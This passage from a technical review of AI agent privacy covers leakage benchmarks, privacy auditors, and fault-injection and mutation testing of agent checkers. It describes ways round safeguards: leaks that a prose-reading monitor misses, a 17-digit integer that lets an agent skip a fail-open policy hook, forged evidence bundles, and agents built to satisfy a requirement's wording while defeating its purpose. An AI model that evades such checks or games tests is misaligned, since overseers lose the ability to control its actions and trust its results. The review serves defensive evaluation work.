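A monitor that reads only the model's prose would miss many of these leaks. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, but a search of their replies found no mention of making an exception to the prohibition.

A model could also use a prohibited value without copying it, for example by offering richer customers a more expensive product. To test this, the researchers varied only the customer's income across 60 calls by the DeepSeek models, and the product tier stayed at "standard" every time. When the policy allowed income to determine the tier, the models used it in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected such a hidden influence.

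The researchers also built a monitor that checks each value's source, purpose and destination before a call runs. In replays based on 12 sessions, it blocked all 12 calls that contained prohibited values. In a second set of replays, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three authorized ones. The monitor recognizes only exact values and conversions that someone has registered, so it would miss a paraphrased value. The replays did not involve a live agent.

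### Agents that operate a user's apps

Agents also disclose too much when nobody is trying to trick them. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 models as personal assistants with access to a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list, a map, a shop and a code editor. Each of the 117 tasks has a list of items that the agent's message must include and another of items that it must not. The tasks cover three kinds of failure:

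- Nearby items (18 tasks). The user asks the agent to send a colleague one line of a to-do list, and the agent includes a fertility appointment from the same list.
- Vague requests (75 tasks). The user wants the manager to get "a quick status update on what's left", and the agent sends the whole list, including a therapy session.
- Wrong recipient (24 tasks). The user asks for a progress report to the team, and the agent adds a medical appointment from a family chat.

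An agent that refuses a task leaks nothing, which can make it look careful. Goel and Gurevych therefore divide the leakage rate *L* by the share of tasks that the agent did not refuse:

*L*ₑ = *L* / (1 − *R*)

where *R* is the refusal rate. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all tasks but refused 41.9%, so it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. The table gives percentages for six of the models. The last three columns count refused tasks as free of leaks:

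| Model | Tasks completed | Refused | Leaked, of tasks attempted | Nearby items | Vague requests | Wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 33.3 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 41.9 | 32.4 | 27.8 | 18.7 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1 | 15.4 | 54.5 | 44.4 | 46.7 | 45.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6 | 22.2 | 80.2 | 22.2 | 81.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 82.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
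| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Twelve of the 15 models leaked in more than half of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks and leaked the most, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed four fifths of the tasks and rarely leaked. A company that chooses an agent by its success rate therefore learns little about how often it leaks. Two models released in July 2026, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna, leaked in 28% and 45% of attempted tasks, mostly by sending information to the wrong recipient.

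In the main test, the models received the contents of the apps as text and wrote a single message. Goel and Gurevych also let the two Claude models click through the apps themselves. Only 24 of these 100 runs got far enough to score, because the agents kept reaching the 20-step limit. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of its 14 scored runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of its 10. Removing the screenshots and leaving only a text description of the screen made no detectable difference for Sonnet. The leaks therefore seem to come more from the mixture of private and work items in the context than from the visual layout.

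### Instructions and enforcement

Goel and Gurevych tested three privacy instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One told the agent to read only the fields the task required, another gave it a four-point checklist, and the third made it name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. Leaks fell from 52% of attempted tasks to between 16% and 19%, and task completion rose from 63% to between 79% and 86%. With the third instruction, more than half of the gain in completion came from GPT-5.4, which rose from 44% to 84%.

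Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, found that instructions reduced leaks much less than in Goel and Gurevych's test. They ran five models on 389 tasks with real open-source email, chat and calendar software, filled with invented records. A general privacy instruction reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 46.8% to 43.0%, and instructions with a specific criterion, such as contextual integrity, reduced it to 40.7% on average. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the choice of models does not explain the gap. Instructions reduced that model's leak rate from 92% to about 30% in Goel and Gurevych's test and from 59% to 54% in Wang and Zhang's. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that Goel and Gurevych's agents wrote their message directly after reading the instruction, whereas Wang and Zhang's first made several tool calls to find the information.

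Enforcing the same criteria worked better. Wang and Zhang had a second model read the tool results and list each piece of information with the five parameters of contextual integrity. Before the agent sent anything, this auditor allowed each item, made it vaguer or blocked it. With contextual integrity as the criterion, leaks fell to 17.8%, while the average helpfulness score barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.59 on a scale from 0 to 3. Some individual cases still turned out badly, including one in which repeatedly making information vaguer left a message that answered nothing.

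Most of the remaining leaks involved information that the auditor had never listed. It had recorded only about 70% of the protected items that the agents read, and it could not block the others. The auditor also lets information through when it fails. Tran and colleagues propose enforcing the rules in the network instead, at a gateway that every outgoing request must pass through. They argue that an agent can't reliably enforce rules on itself, because text that manipulates the agent also manipulates the enforcement.

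The audit mainly affects what leaves the agent. With the audit, 74% of the protected items still entered the agent's context, down from 79% without it. Tests that check only the final message miss this earlier disclosure to the model. *AgentSCOPE* (2026) reports that the vast majority of violations by seven models occurred at intermediate stages.

### Disclosure by combination

Combining sources can disclose information that none of them states. Stanford Law School's *Context Stewardship* describes an assistant with permission to read a calendar, an email account and a customer database. The calendar has a medical appointment, an email mentions test results, and the database contains an insurance tier. Together they point to a health condition. Someone approved each source, but nobody considered what the assistant could infer from all three.

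A small example shows why checks on single items miss this. Two customers, Anna and Ben, have the numbers 1 and 2 in random order, and one of them, with equal probability, has a heart condition. Item *A* is Anna's number, and item *B* is the number of the customer with the condition. Either item alone leaves the chance that Anna is ill at 50%, but both together settle the question. If *S* is the answer and *I* measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, then

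*I*(*S*; *A*) = 0 and *I*(*S*; *B*) = 0, but *I*(*S*; *A*, *B*) = 1.

A checker that allows only items revealing nothing about Anna's health would allow both. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proves a related result, that a chain of agents can reveal much more as a whole even if each agent's output stays within its own limit. Field tiers have the same gap because they treat each field separately, but a log of declared transfers would at least let someone look for harmful combinations later.

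As sources are added, it soon becomes impossible to review every combination in advance. Three sources can combine in four ways, and fifteen in 32,752. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the problem unsolved in general, partly because the function that combines the sources is a neural network without a formal specification.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured the risk in 119 scenarios. Each of several agents held one harmless table, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases. Another model questioned them one at a time and tried to join the answers into something sensitive. The same agents also received questions whose combined answer was harmless. The table gives percentages for three of the defenses:

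| Defending model | Defense | Sensitive combinations blocked | Harmless combinations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary reasoning | 31.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Guess the questioner's aim | 88.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Shared history and vote | 86.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary reasoning | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Guess the questioner's aim | 96.6 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shared history and vote | 89.9 | 69.7 |
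| GPT-5 | Ordinary reasoning | 70.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 | Guess the questioner's aim | 94.2 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5 | Shared history and vote | 88.0 | 66.3 |

In the voting defense, the agents pool their past questions and answers, and a single vote can block a reply. This defense stopped most sensitive combinations without reducing the harmless ones. However, the agents both blocked the sensitive combination and completed the harmless one in only 53 to 62% of the paired scenarios. Pooling also discloses each agent's past answers to all the others, which a company may not want. The attacker had a correct plan of questions from the start, so real attackers might succeed less often.

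A single agent can combine facts into a sensitive one even when there is no attacker. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents 288 invented cases in which a sensitive fact emerges only when the agent joins memories from several sessions. The agent may then mention that fact during a task that doesn't need it. What the combined memories revealed depended more on how they connected than on the values they contained.

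*Context Stewardship* proposes that companies write down, for each use of an agent, what the agent may infer from each combination of sources. For example, an assistant might be allowed to combine calendars and email habits to find a meeting time, but not to guess someone's health. The essay concedes that such a list will sometimes be wrong or incomplete. It also recommends giving an agent only the sources its task needs. An agent given three sources instead of ten has four possible combinations of two or more sources, rather than 1,013.

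### From simulated leaks to real ones

The designers of these tests invented the people and chose situations in which leaks were likely. Goel and Gurevych generated tasks automatically and kept those in which trial models tended to complete the work and leak something serious, so their average leakage rate of 68% describes hard cases. They advise using the rates to rank agents, not to estimate leakage in daily use. Even a ranking or the effect of a defense can depend on the tasks, as the conflicting results on instructions show. Like the tests of outdated context, these simulations show that a failure can occur but not how often it does in practice. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) states the same limit for its case studies of agents that identify people from scattered clues.

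Wang and Zhang's test is closer to daily use because it runs in real software, where the agent has to find the records itself. But they could not convert 104 of the 493 original scenarios, including those with group chats, which probably makes their leakage rates too low. They used three language models to identify leaks, and no person has checked the results. In Goel and Gurevych's study, two people independently reviewed 50 outputs and largely agreed with the automatic scoring.

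The lists of forbidden items are also debatable. In one of Goel and Gurevych's runs, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a manager named Nora the remaining items on a to-do list, and the agent sent all twelve. The scorer flagged the plumber, the vet, the dry cleaner and a file for an outside contact, but not the annual physical checkup. Another reviewer might have flagged different items, and some users would not mind if their manager knew about the plumber. A company could better estimate how much its own agents disclose by having people review a random sample of their outgoing tool calls.

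### How much context agents should get

In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the security expert Bruce Schneier call for a strict legal rule that AI companies may collect and use only the data necessary for a task the user has specified and authorized. They would allow exceptions only with demonstrably informed consent, which for them means more than a few clicks.

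Their reasons include privacy, control and security. Confining an agent to a defined task keeps it from taking on other tasks, and data that a company has deleted or never collected can't be stolen. They do not expect the market to produce this result, because companies profit from collecting data.

European law already contains much of the principle of minimal disclosure. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a law firm's commentary on AI training, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. What is necessary depends on the purpose, so a company could weaken the rule by declaring that its agent's purpose is to help with anything. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists overly broad purposes and processing more personal information than the task requires among the risks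 of agents. Spain's regulator published a guide to agents in February 2026. It recommends access policies, data catalogues, filtering and replacing names with pseudonyms, according to Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*.

The opposing argument is that an agent often needs personal details to understand what its user wants. An assistant that can't see a medical appointment may schedule a meeting over it. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that removing sensitive details from prompts often makes the answers worse, and that how much a detail helps depends on the task. Combining sources can also be useful, for example to find duplicate insurance claims (Patil and colleagues) or to compare workloads with meeting schedules and relieve overworked staff (*Context Stewardship*). The user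 may not know in advance which sources such a task requires.

Frischmann and Schneier reply that the industry usually invokes convenience to justify collecting everything. They note that law firms, hospitals and banks already restrict agents to defined tasks and limit the data they collect, while consumers are told to hand over access to everything. They also consider some friction useful because it makes people decide what an agent may do. But private users lack the staff that a hospital has to define tasks and review permissions. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), which Frischmann and Schneier cite in support, also recommends task-based limits on data collection, but warns against repeating the web's proliferation of cookie banners.

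Measurements vary widely on how much restricting an agent reduces its usefulness. Goel and Gurevych tested a separate model that removed private details from finished messages without knowing the task. It reduced leaks from 38% to 10%, but completed tasks fell from 63% to 23% because it also deleted information that the recipient needed. Wang and Zhang's auditor knew the task and had almost no effect on average helpfulness. In Patil and colleagues' test, making agents guess the questioner's aim reduced the share of harmless requests they fulfilled by 2 to 13 percentage points. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, reports that neither larger models nor longer reasoning resolved the conflict between limiting disclosure and completing tasks.

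These results support Frischmann and Schneier's claim that useful agents don't need unlimited freedom with personal data, at least when the restrictions take the task into account. But most of the measurements cover only what agents send, and Frischmann and Schneier would also restrict what agents may collect. The agents Wang and Zhang audited still read about three quarters of the protected items, so their helpfulness is little evidence of how helpful they would be if they could read less.

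The evidence on smaller inputs comes mostly from short tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that a strong model did not need most of the sensitive details in single prompts. *Minim* (2026), a filter for web pages, passed on about 12% of the elements on a page and lost slightly more of the relevant content than ordinary language models asked to do the filtering. Longer tasks are harder to restrict because one instruction can lead to actions in several services with different norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the relevant contexts may be difficult to identify beforehand, and that researchers disagree about whether contextual integrity needs revising for agents. None of these experiments measured how often an agent that starts with little data would have to ask for more, or how carefully users would answer.

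## Tests of the checkers themselves

A bug in a checker can make it accept contexts it should reject. Such a bug is hard to notice in daily use, because an accepted context looks the same whether or not the checker worked correctly.

Software engineers use two methods to find these bugs. In fault injection, a tester gives the checker a context with one known fault and sees whether the checker rejects it. In mutation testing, the tester makes a small change to the checker itself, such as removing one rule, and reruns the existing tests. The changed copy, called a mutant, is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if they all pass. A surviving mutant usually means that a programmer could break the checker in the same way by accident without any test failing. Some survivors are harmless because the change doesn't affect what the checker does.

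The purchasing agent's checker would need at least these tests:

| Fault | Fault injection | Mutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Stale digest | Lower the spending limit to 3,000 after the harness has recorded the policy's digest. The checker must report a stale digest. | Delete the comparison of the two digests. A test must fail. |
| Undeclared source | Add the note about the supplier to the prompt without a manifest entry. The checker must report text without a source. | Delete the rule that rejects text outside every entry. A test must fail. |
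| Raw context leak | Replace "approved: yes" with the whole supplier record. The checker must report a forbidden full record. | Delete the comparison with the permitted form. A test must fail. |

The tests also need a correct context that the checker must accept, since a checker that rejects everything would detect every injected fault.

Suppose a tester checks for the leak by inserting the full record but leaves the digest of "approved: yes" in the manifest. The digest check then rejects the context, and the test passes even after someone has deleted the disclosure rule. The tester has to recompute the digest so that only the disclosure rule can cause a rejection. *SkillEffect* (2026) tests a checker for agent tools in this way. The checker rejected all 500 faulty proposals, although their hashes were correct, and accepted all 60 valid ones. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*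 (2026) also recomputes the digests and counts a rejection only if the checker gives the intended reason.

An injected fault can also be too easy to find. *CatchBench* (2026) creates stale reads in recorded runs of programming agents by linking a step to an earlier version of a file. It warns that the injection may leave traces, and a detector could then score well by finding those instead of the stale read.

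### CONTINUITY's fault-injection suite

Zheng and Yang tested CONTINUITY, which traces the values in an agent's action to their sources, against 32 classes of fault. These include an expired release, a changed source value and a reused permit. They put each fault into four domains (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents) and generated 20 variants in each, with different names, amounts and identifiers, for a total of 2,560 attacks. They added 700 legitimate tasks and 200 ambiguous ones, in which a value from an untrusted source had no release.

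An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful effect in a simulated world. Zheng and Yang compared the full system with six incomplete sets of checks:

| Checks in use | Attacks with a harmful effect | Fault-domain pairs stopped, of 128 | Ambiguous tasks referred for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Policy check at a gateway | 96.9% | 4 | 0% |
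| Gateway check with provenance | 84.4% | 20 | 100% |
| Permit for the exact action | 81.3% | 24 | 0% |
| Gateway check and permit | 65.6% | 44 | 100% |
| All of CONTINUITY | 0% | 128 | 100% |

All seven versions completed every legitimate task. The strongest incomplete set checks the action at the gateway and issues a permit for the final action, but doesn't verify what happens in between, when an adapter could replace the recipient. Zheng and Yang built these incomplete sets for comparison, so the 65.6% does not describe any competing product.

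The 20 variants of each fault add little, because they evidently succeeded or failed together. The strongest incomplete set failed on 84 of the 128 pairs, or 65.6%, which is also its failure rate over all 2,560 attacks. The other rows match in the same way. The numbers of pairs stopped are all multiples of four, which suggests that the domain made little difference either. The suite is therefore closer to 32 separate tests than to 2,560.

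Zero failures in 2,560 independent random trials would put the true failure rate below about 0.12% at the 95% confidence level, while zero failures in 32 would only put it below about 9%. Even 9% would be too low a limit here, because Zheng and Yang designed the faults themselves instead of sampling real attacks. They give no confidence intervals and call their results conformance results, meaning that the program did what its specification requires in the cases they wrote.

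They also removed one check at a time, which is a form of mutation testing, and ran one attack for each of the 128 pairs:

| Check removed | Pairs that succeeded again |
|---|---|
| Provenance of individual fields | 24 |
| Contracts for each component | 24 |
| Control of every route to the outside | 24 |
| Authentication of the starting point | 16 |
| Typed releases | 12 |
| Transformation witnesses | 8 |
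| Protection against replay | 8 |
| Current policy, context manifest, revocation and six others | 4 each |
| Rule that authority must not grow | 0 |

The last row is zero because other checks rejected the same attacks. The suite contained no fault that only the authority rule could stop, so the zero does not show that the rule is useless. The overlap makes the system safer, but the tests would not detect a broken authority rule.

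None of the 32 classes is a raw context leak. The suite includes a missing commitment to the context manifest, but not prompt text that the manifest omits, because CONTINUITY leaves the completeness of the manifest to the harness. The result of zero harmful effects therefore does not apply to the purchasing agent's undeclared note.

No language model took part either. Zheng and Yang wrote the harmful proposals themselves, which makes sense for testing the last barrier before an action but doesn't measure how often a model would make such proposals. The test also doesn't measure how often legitimate tasks would lack the required evidence, because all 300 legitimate tasks that used outside data came with a valid release.

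Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The median verification took 4.21 milliseconds, and the whole sequence up to the simulated action took 7.17. These times exclude the model, the network and permanent storage.

### Four ways to forge a bundle

An author who tests a checker only against known attacks can overlook most of its rules. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes this happening with a verifier for evidence bundles. Each bundle contains result files, their digests and headline figures. The verifier recomputes the digests and is supposed to recompute the headline figures from the files. Accepted bundles go into a public registry.

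An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, first showed that the verifier accepted a false bundle. He replaced a results file with the single word `null`, recorded the correct digest of the new file and declared 9,999 results where there had been 3. The verifier found nothing to compare with the false figure and reported success. Hill merged D'Erme's fix and then found four more forgeries that passed:

- Numbers written as text. The verifier compared only numeric values, so it skipped `"9999"` in quotation marks.
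- A deleted check. Each bundle lists the figures to recompute, and removing a figure's check from the list left the figure almost unrestricted.
- A capital letter. The verifier gave an unknown severity label a weight of zero. Changing the case of labels on failed tests, for example from "critical" to "Critical", lowered a vulnerability score from 0.45 to 0.
- Missing identifiers. The verifier rejected a wrong version identifier but accepted the bundle if the field was absent.

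The digests were correct in all four forgeries. The verifier reported success for comparisons it never made, which Hill calls a "vacuous pass". The purchasing agent's checker could have the same kind of bug. It might skip the freshness check if an entry has no digest, or apply no disclosure limit if someone misspells "yes-or-no answer". To fail closed, it has to reject missing, unreadable and unknown values as well as wrong ones.

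Hill then disabled the verifier's 112 rejection rules one at a time. For 75 of them, no test failed. The largest group of these, with 26 rules, compared declared figures with values recomputed from the raw records. Others compared summaries or version identifiers, or rejected unreadable or malformed files. The tests mainly covered forgeries that Hill had already imagined, such as a wrong digest, and rarely covered bundles whose contents disagreed with each other.

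Hill kept 16 deliberately damaged bundles to prove that the verifier could reject something. By themselves, these bundles detected only 10 of the 112 deletions. They could not have detected more than 16, because each bundle can reveal at most one deleted rule. If a bundle breaks two rules, the verifier still rejects it when either one is deleted.

Fixing the four bugs barely changed the result. The fixes added seven rules, and the tests then detected 39 of 119 deletions, but still only 37 of the original 112. Hill then added 75 tests, one for each untested rule, and detection rose to 112 of 119. Hill points out that much of that gain was certain in advance, because he wrote each new test to fail when its rule was deleted.

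One early run falsely reported a score of 119 out of 119. Two tests were already failing before Hill disabled any rule, so the script counted every mutant as detected. The script now starts only if all tests pass on the unchanged verifier.

A later perfect score, 143 out of 143, was genuine, but the verifier still accepted a bad bundle in which D'Erme had replaced a file with a link to an identical file outside the bundle. No rule prohibited this, and mutation testing could not reveal the gap because it only deletes rules that exist. For the same reason, the surviving mutants pointed to three of Hill's four forgeries but not to the one with the deleted check.

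### Rules that check only one direction

A checker can also implement only half of a rule. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined software that turns recordings of agents into text for a language model to grade. Two checkers, written by different writers from the same plan, were supposed to confirm that every tool call had a result and every result had a call. Both checked for missing results but not for missing calls, so they accepted a result that the researchers had added without a call.

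The purchasing agent's checker would make the same mistake if it confirmed that every manifest entry appears in the prompt but not that all text in the prompt has a manifest entry. The tests in *Text2NGAC* (2026), which extracts access policies from documents, had a similar gap. They started from the sentences in the document, so they detected none of the permissions that the researchers had added without a supporting sentence. The corrected tests detected all of these permissions. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that a one-sided check that goes through only the items present will also pass if the faulty item is removed.

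The software that Xia and colleagues studied had other faults that matching digests did not reveal. It left out every structured tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be graded appeared blank. The digests still matched because the software computed them after the omission. For one grading model, the missing calls inflated the measured effect from 2 to 13. One checker also computed its expected digest from a text it had loaded, then compared it with a digest of that same text, so the check could never fail.

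Even after one program reported an error, the later steps could continue, and a stand-in for the grading model read the faulty text. Xia and colleagues added three controls and tested them with 19 constructed faults. The controls stopped 18 before the stand-in read anything, and the remaining fault was an old script that never ran. A test of the purchasing agent therefore has to follow a rejected context to the model call and confirm that the harness does not send it.

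### One policy at four interception points

A company may enforce one policy in several places, and each place can lose different information. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested this on Oathpost, Shaw's own system. Oathpost can intercept an agent's action inside the agent's program, at a gateway to MCP tools, at a network proxy, or in a hook that a programming agent runs before each tool call. All four send a description of the action to the same decision service.

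Shaw injected ten kinds of fault into the last three interception points. The tests detected all 2,660 combinations of fault and case in which the fault could make a difference. When an interception point dropped the arguments of a tool call, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases. The tests detected these only because they compared the recorded request with what the agent had sent, as well as comparing the decisions. Such a fault does no harm until the company adds a rule that depends on the missing argument.

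The faults came from the test suite's own list, so Shaw also made 149 small changes to the interception points' code. The tests did not detect 73 of them. Many of these affected code that the tests never reached or fields that no rule used, but one revealed a real gap. The gateway and the proxy could both drop the `authority_source` field, which records on whose authority the agent is acting, and the packaged tests still passed.

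The tests included cases with this field, but in all of them one agent was also acting on behalf of another. The tests could not send such cases through the gateway or the proxy, so the suite marked them "not expressible" and skipped them. When Shaw generated cases with an authority source but no delegation, those cases revealed the missing field at both the gateway and the proxy.

The 1,360 generated cases also exposed a bug in the hook. Before contacting the decision service, the hook measured the size of the tool's input by converting it to the canonical form of RFC 8785. The conversion software accepted only integers smaller than 2⁵³ in absolute value, and the hook treated any error as "input too large". If the session was set to fail closed, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. If the session was set to fail open, the default for roles in Oathpost, the hook gave no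 verdict and only increased a counter of missing evidence. In such a session, an agent could avoid the policy by including a 17-digit integer in its call, if the programming agent's own permission settings allowed the call.

Apart from five cases with such numbers, the three interception points gave the same result as the first one in all 1,865 comparisons. This agreement covers only some of the 1,540 cases, because the tests could not send 1,188 (77%) through the hook or 1,195 (78%) through the gateway. Most of these gaps came from the test software, and a better test could close them. But a gateway without target rules has the same problem in actual use. A rule that restricts where data may go receives no destination, counts as "not applicable" and lets the call through.

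Using two policy engines provides some protection. Oathpost evaluates each request with both and refuses to decide if they disagree about which rules failed. Of 343 mutants of the engines and their shared code that Shaw could load, 228 made the engines disagree on at least one case, and 86 survived every test. Another five changed shared code so that both engines gave the same wrong answer, and only cases with an expected result written by a person detected them. Two checkers can also agree because they share a mistake in their plan, as in Xia and colleagues' test.

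### A limit on what suppliers receive

Tests of disclosure limits are rarer. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, include one in their evaluation of a runtime from their company, Two Much Labs. The runtime sits between an agent and outside suppliers of services. A contract lists the fields that a supplier may receive, and the runtime removes all others before sending the request. Waghmare and Sufi disabled five mechanisms one at a time and ran the same 43 tests each time:

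| Mechanism disabled | Tests that failed, of 43 |
|---|---|
| Removal of fields the supplier may not receive | 2 |
| Check that the supplier is eligible | 15 |
| Refusal of unauthorized requests | 4 |
| Protection when the outcome is unknown | 3 |
| Memory of completed requests | 2 |

The tests detected all five changes, but only two of the 43 tests would fail if the runtime sent every supplier the full data. If someone removed those two, the fault would go undetected. Waghmare and Sufi switched off each mechanism completely, so the experiment does not show whether the tests would detect a subtler fault, such as a filter that misses one sensitive field. They used scripted requests and no language model, and they describe the five changes as a selection, not a measure of overall test quality.

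*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) reports a similar weakness in tests of multi-agent systems. Of all the changes tested, the baseline test suites detected the silent removal of a restriction least often, in only 19 to 28% of cases. A missing restriction is easy to overlook because ordinary tasks still succeed, as in the purchasing agent's raw context leak.

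Waghmare and Sufi also examined a program that decides whether a replacement supplier behaves like the old one. It accepts the replacement if the contract and policies are unchanged and every test case gives the expected result. They generated 160 possible records, and the program accepted four. One of the four contained no test cases. "Every case passed" is true of an empty list, so an untested supplier met the requirement.

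### Reading a claim of zero violations

Suppose the company's monthly report states that the checker found zero violations in 30,000 orders. Let *k* be the number of orders with a certain fault and *q* the probability that the checker detects it in any one order. If the detections are independent, the probability of a report of zero is

(1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

A report of zero is practically impossible with 20 faulty orders and *q* = 0.9, but it is certain with *q* = 0, however many orders are faulty. A checker that examines only the manifest has *q* = 0 for undeclared notes, so its report of zero would contain no information about them.

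The company can estimate *q* by injecting known faults during the same month, with the final order switched off. A more useful report would list them along with the number of orders that each rule examined. The figures here are invented:

| Rule | Orders examined | Violations found | Injected faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest matches the current source | 29,400 | 0 | 50 of 50 |
| All text has a declared source | 30,000 | 0 | 0 of 50 |
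| No more than the permitted form | 0 | 0 | 50 of 50 |

Only the zero in the first row is good evidence. If the 50 injected faults were a random sample of their kind, rather than copies of one fault, the checker detects at least about 94% of such faults, at the 95% confidence level. The company would also have to find out what happened to the other 600 orders, because a checker that fails open would have let them through. The rule in the second row does not work. The rule in the third works but never ran on a real order, perhaps because the manifests left the permitted form empty.

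The choice of injected faults remains a weakness, especially when the checker's author makes it. *Bounded Loops* reduces this problem by withholding the checker from whoever writes the faults. Five AI agents saw only a task's instructions, its stated purpose and a finished result. They had to change the result so that it met the wording of the requirement but defeated its purpose. For example, when the requirement was a test for every module of a program, one evasion was a test that checked nothing.

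Even a varied set of mutants does not represent every real bug. Hill cites work by Just and colleagues on 357 real faults in five programs. Of those faults, 17% corresponded to none of the mutants that common methods generate. A company therefore also needs people to examine a sample of the contexts that its checker accepted, including the full text sent to the model.
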